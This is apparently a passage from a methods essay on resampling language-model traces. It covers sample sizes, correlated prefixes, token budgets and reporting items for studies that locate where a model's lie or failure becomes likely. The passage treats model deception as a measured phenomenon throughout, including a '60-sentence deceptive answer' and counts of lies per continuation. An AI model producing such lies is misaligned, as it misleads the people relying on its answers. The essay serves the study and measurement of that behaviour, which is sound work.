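Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the same rule for benchmarks, with problems in place of traces. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems, so repetition had little noise to remove. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*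 (2026) similarly found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Repetition is more useful in a resampling study that selects open traces, because there is more noise within each trace.

A study with one continuation per trace can't separate σ_b from σ_w, so repeats also have a use that the formula leaves out. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the disagreement between repeated runs to tighten its error bounds. On a coding benchmark, with 1,100 outputs per model, its intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

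The rule applies only to averages. If researchers want to know in what share of traces the lie depends on a single sentence, they must classify each trace, and with ten continuations per cut they will misclassify many of them. These errors bias the estimated share upward, because noise creates large apparent jumps in flat traces more often than it hides real ones. Adding traces makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

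### Prefixes of one trace are not separate cases

A study with 20 traces and 15 cuts in each has 300 prefixes, but they are not 300 independent cases. Two neighbouring prefixes share nearly all of their text, so if one has a high probability of a lie, the other probably does too. Treating n related measurements as independent understates the variance of their average by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)·ρ,

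where ρ is the correlation between measurements from the same trace. With n = 15 and ρ = 0.7, the factor is 10.8. The 300 prefixes then give about as much information as 28 independent ones, and an interval that ignores this is less than a third as wide as it should be.

Traces from the same task resemble one another too. The 47 failed runs that Shen and colleagues analysed came from only 18 tasks. When language models tried to name the first mistake in these runs, 81% of their answers fell after the largest drop or at a step where the success rate did not drop. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of 75% to 87%. Shen and colleagues also drew whole tasks at random, with all their runs and answers, and recalculated the share each time. This gave an interval of 70% to 92%, which is nearly twice as wide and is the appropriate one for claims about other tasks.

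### Three traces with 100 million tokens each

Meng and colleagues gave each of their training runs 100 million generated tokens, including replays. At the invented prices used earlier, those tokens cost $1,000. The table shows what the same budget could achieve on three very different traces. The smallest jump is the one the first grid of cuts detects with 80% power in the worst case, after correction for the number of boundaries.

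| | 60-sentence deceptive answer | 20,000-token reasoning trace | 200,000-token agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | one sentence | 1,000 tokens | 5 steps |
| Continuations per cut | 400 | 200 | 30 |
| Standard error of a level | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.09 |
| Smallest jump | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Point of no return | to the sentence | to the sentence | to within 5 steps |

With 20 tokens per sentence, the full budget would cover about 2,700 continuations at every sentence, which is more than most questions need. Using 400 takes 15 million tokens and is enough to estimate the level at every sentence, detect any jump of at least 0.15, and locate the point of no return. A further 62 million tokens would cover 17 other deceptive answers with 100 continuations per sentence, which would support a general claim better than extra precision on the first answer. This plan would not show the effect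 of single tokens. Spending the whole budget on a token-by-token curve of the one answer would allow about 139 continuations per token, enough to find jumps of 0.3.

For the reasoning trace, it is better to start with 20 cuts than to cut after each of its 1,000 sentences, which would leave ten continuations per cut and a standard error of 0.16. The 20 cuts take 42 million tokens at 200 continuations each. Bisecting the three intervals with the largest changes, with 100 continuations per cut, takes about 18 million. Fresh samples on both sides of the three resulting sentences, 200 per side, take 12 million and measure each jump to within about 0.10. Another 6 million narrow down the point of no return. That leaves 22 million in case the continuations run longer than the text they replace. This design does not measure the individual effects of most sentences, and it can miss a plan that the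 model forms and abandons within 50 sentences.

*Interlock* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, reports that 32,370 agent runs averaged 84,293 tokens and 28 turns. Of these runs, 95% were shorter than about 171,500 tokens, so a run of 200,000 tokens is unusually long. With a similar number of tokens per turn, it would have around 60 turns. The paper's training data contain about 17,000 model-written tokens per run, roughly a fifth of the average length. The rest is mostly text that the model only reads.

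If the model wrote 40,000 of the 200,000 tokens, the average continuation would generate 20,000 tokens, and 100 million generated tokens would be enough for 5,000 continuations. But generated tokens are the wrong measure here, because *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens drive the cost of coding agents. After every tool call, the software sends the whole context to the model again. With evenly spaced cuts, the average continuation uses about 4 million cached input tokens. These cost $0.80 at the invented prices, and new tool output adds $0.16 and generated text $0.20, for a total of $1.16. The 5,000 continuations would cost $5,800, and $1,000 would pay for about 860.

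A grid with a cut every five steps and 30 continuations per cut uses 360 continuations in total. If all 30 fail at a cut, the success rate there is below 0.10 with 95% confidence, so the grid can place the point of no return to within five steps. Searching inside the interval with the largest drop takes about 150 more, and 100 fresh continuations on each side of the chosen step measure that drop to within about 0.14. The remaining 150 can be used to repeat a few cuts with a full step allowance, to check whether the agent failed only because it ran out of steps. The study cannot measure small drops, rank several similar ones, or compare this run with others. It also needs a run whose commands replay correctly, so it is worth testing the replay before running any continuations.

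The best way to divide a budget depends on the purpose, as it did for the cuts of a single trace. Meng and colleagues compared dividing replays uniformly with giving more to the decisions that mattered most for training. The uniform division had a slightly lower average error per decision (0.065 against 0.067), but the targeted one reduced the error in the training signal by 7%.

### What to report

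Existing guidance only partly covers this kind of study. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves agent evaluations out of its best-practice document because they raise further questions, such as how to configure the sandbox. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists common faults in benchmark analysis, including unstated assumptions and poorly measured uncertainty. A resampling study can avoid both faults by publishing the following.

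| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Outcomes and continuations at every cut, as counts | To calculate intervals and pool neighbouring cuts |
| Spacing in tokens as well as in sentences or steps | To see what could be hidden between cuts and compare models |
| How the study chose its cuts and when it stopped sampling | To judge how much the search exaggerated the jumps |
| Which continuations are fresh | To find an estimate free of that exaggeration |
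| Every trace considered, with the reason for each exclusion | To know which traces the results describe |
| Runs from each prompt, and how many had the outcome | To estimate p(0) and weight selected traces |
| Model, temperature, top-p, and token and step limits | To know which p(k) the study estimated |
| The judge's error rates, and the number of unfinished runs | To estimate bias that more samples can't remove |
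| Tokens generated and read, and tool time | To plan a similar study |

The counts of lies and continuations matter most, because a rise in probability from 0.30 to 0.65 could mean 6 and then 13 lies in 20 continuations each, or 300 and then 650 in 1,000 each.

Shen and colleagues come close to this standard. They trace their sample from 1,200 runs to 84 eligible failures, 58 selected runs, six replacements for runs that didn't replay, and the final 47. They list every threshold of the search and state that they fixed these before the first run. They also disclose that they raised the limit per task from two runs to three because so few tasks qualified, and that they added one of the judges after looking at six runs. Merrill and Srivastava publish their corpus, which should let others recompute the jumps, but their paper gives two different temperatures for it. Storing the sampling settings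 with each continuation would prevent such doubt.
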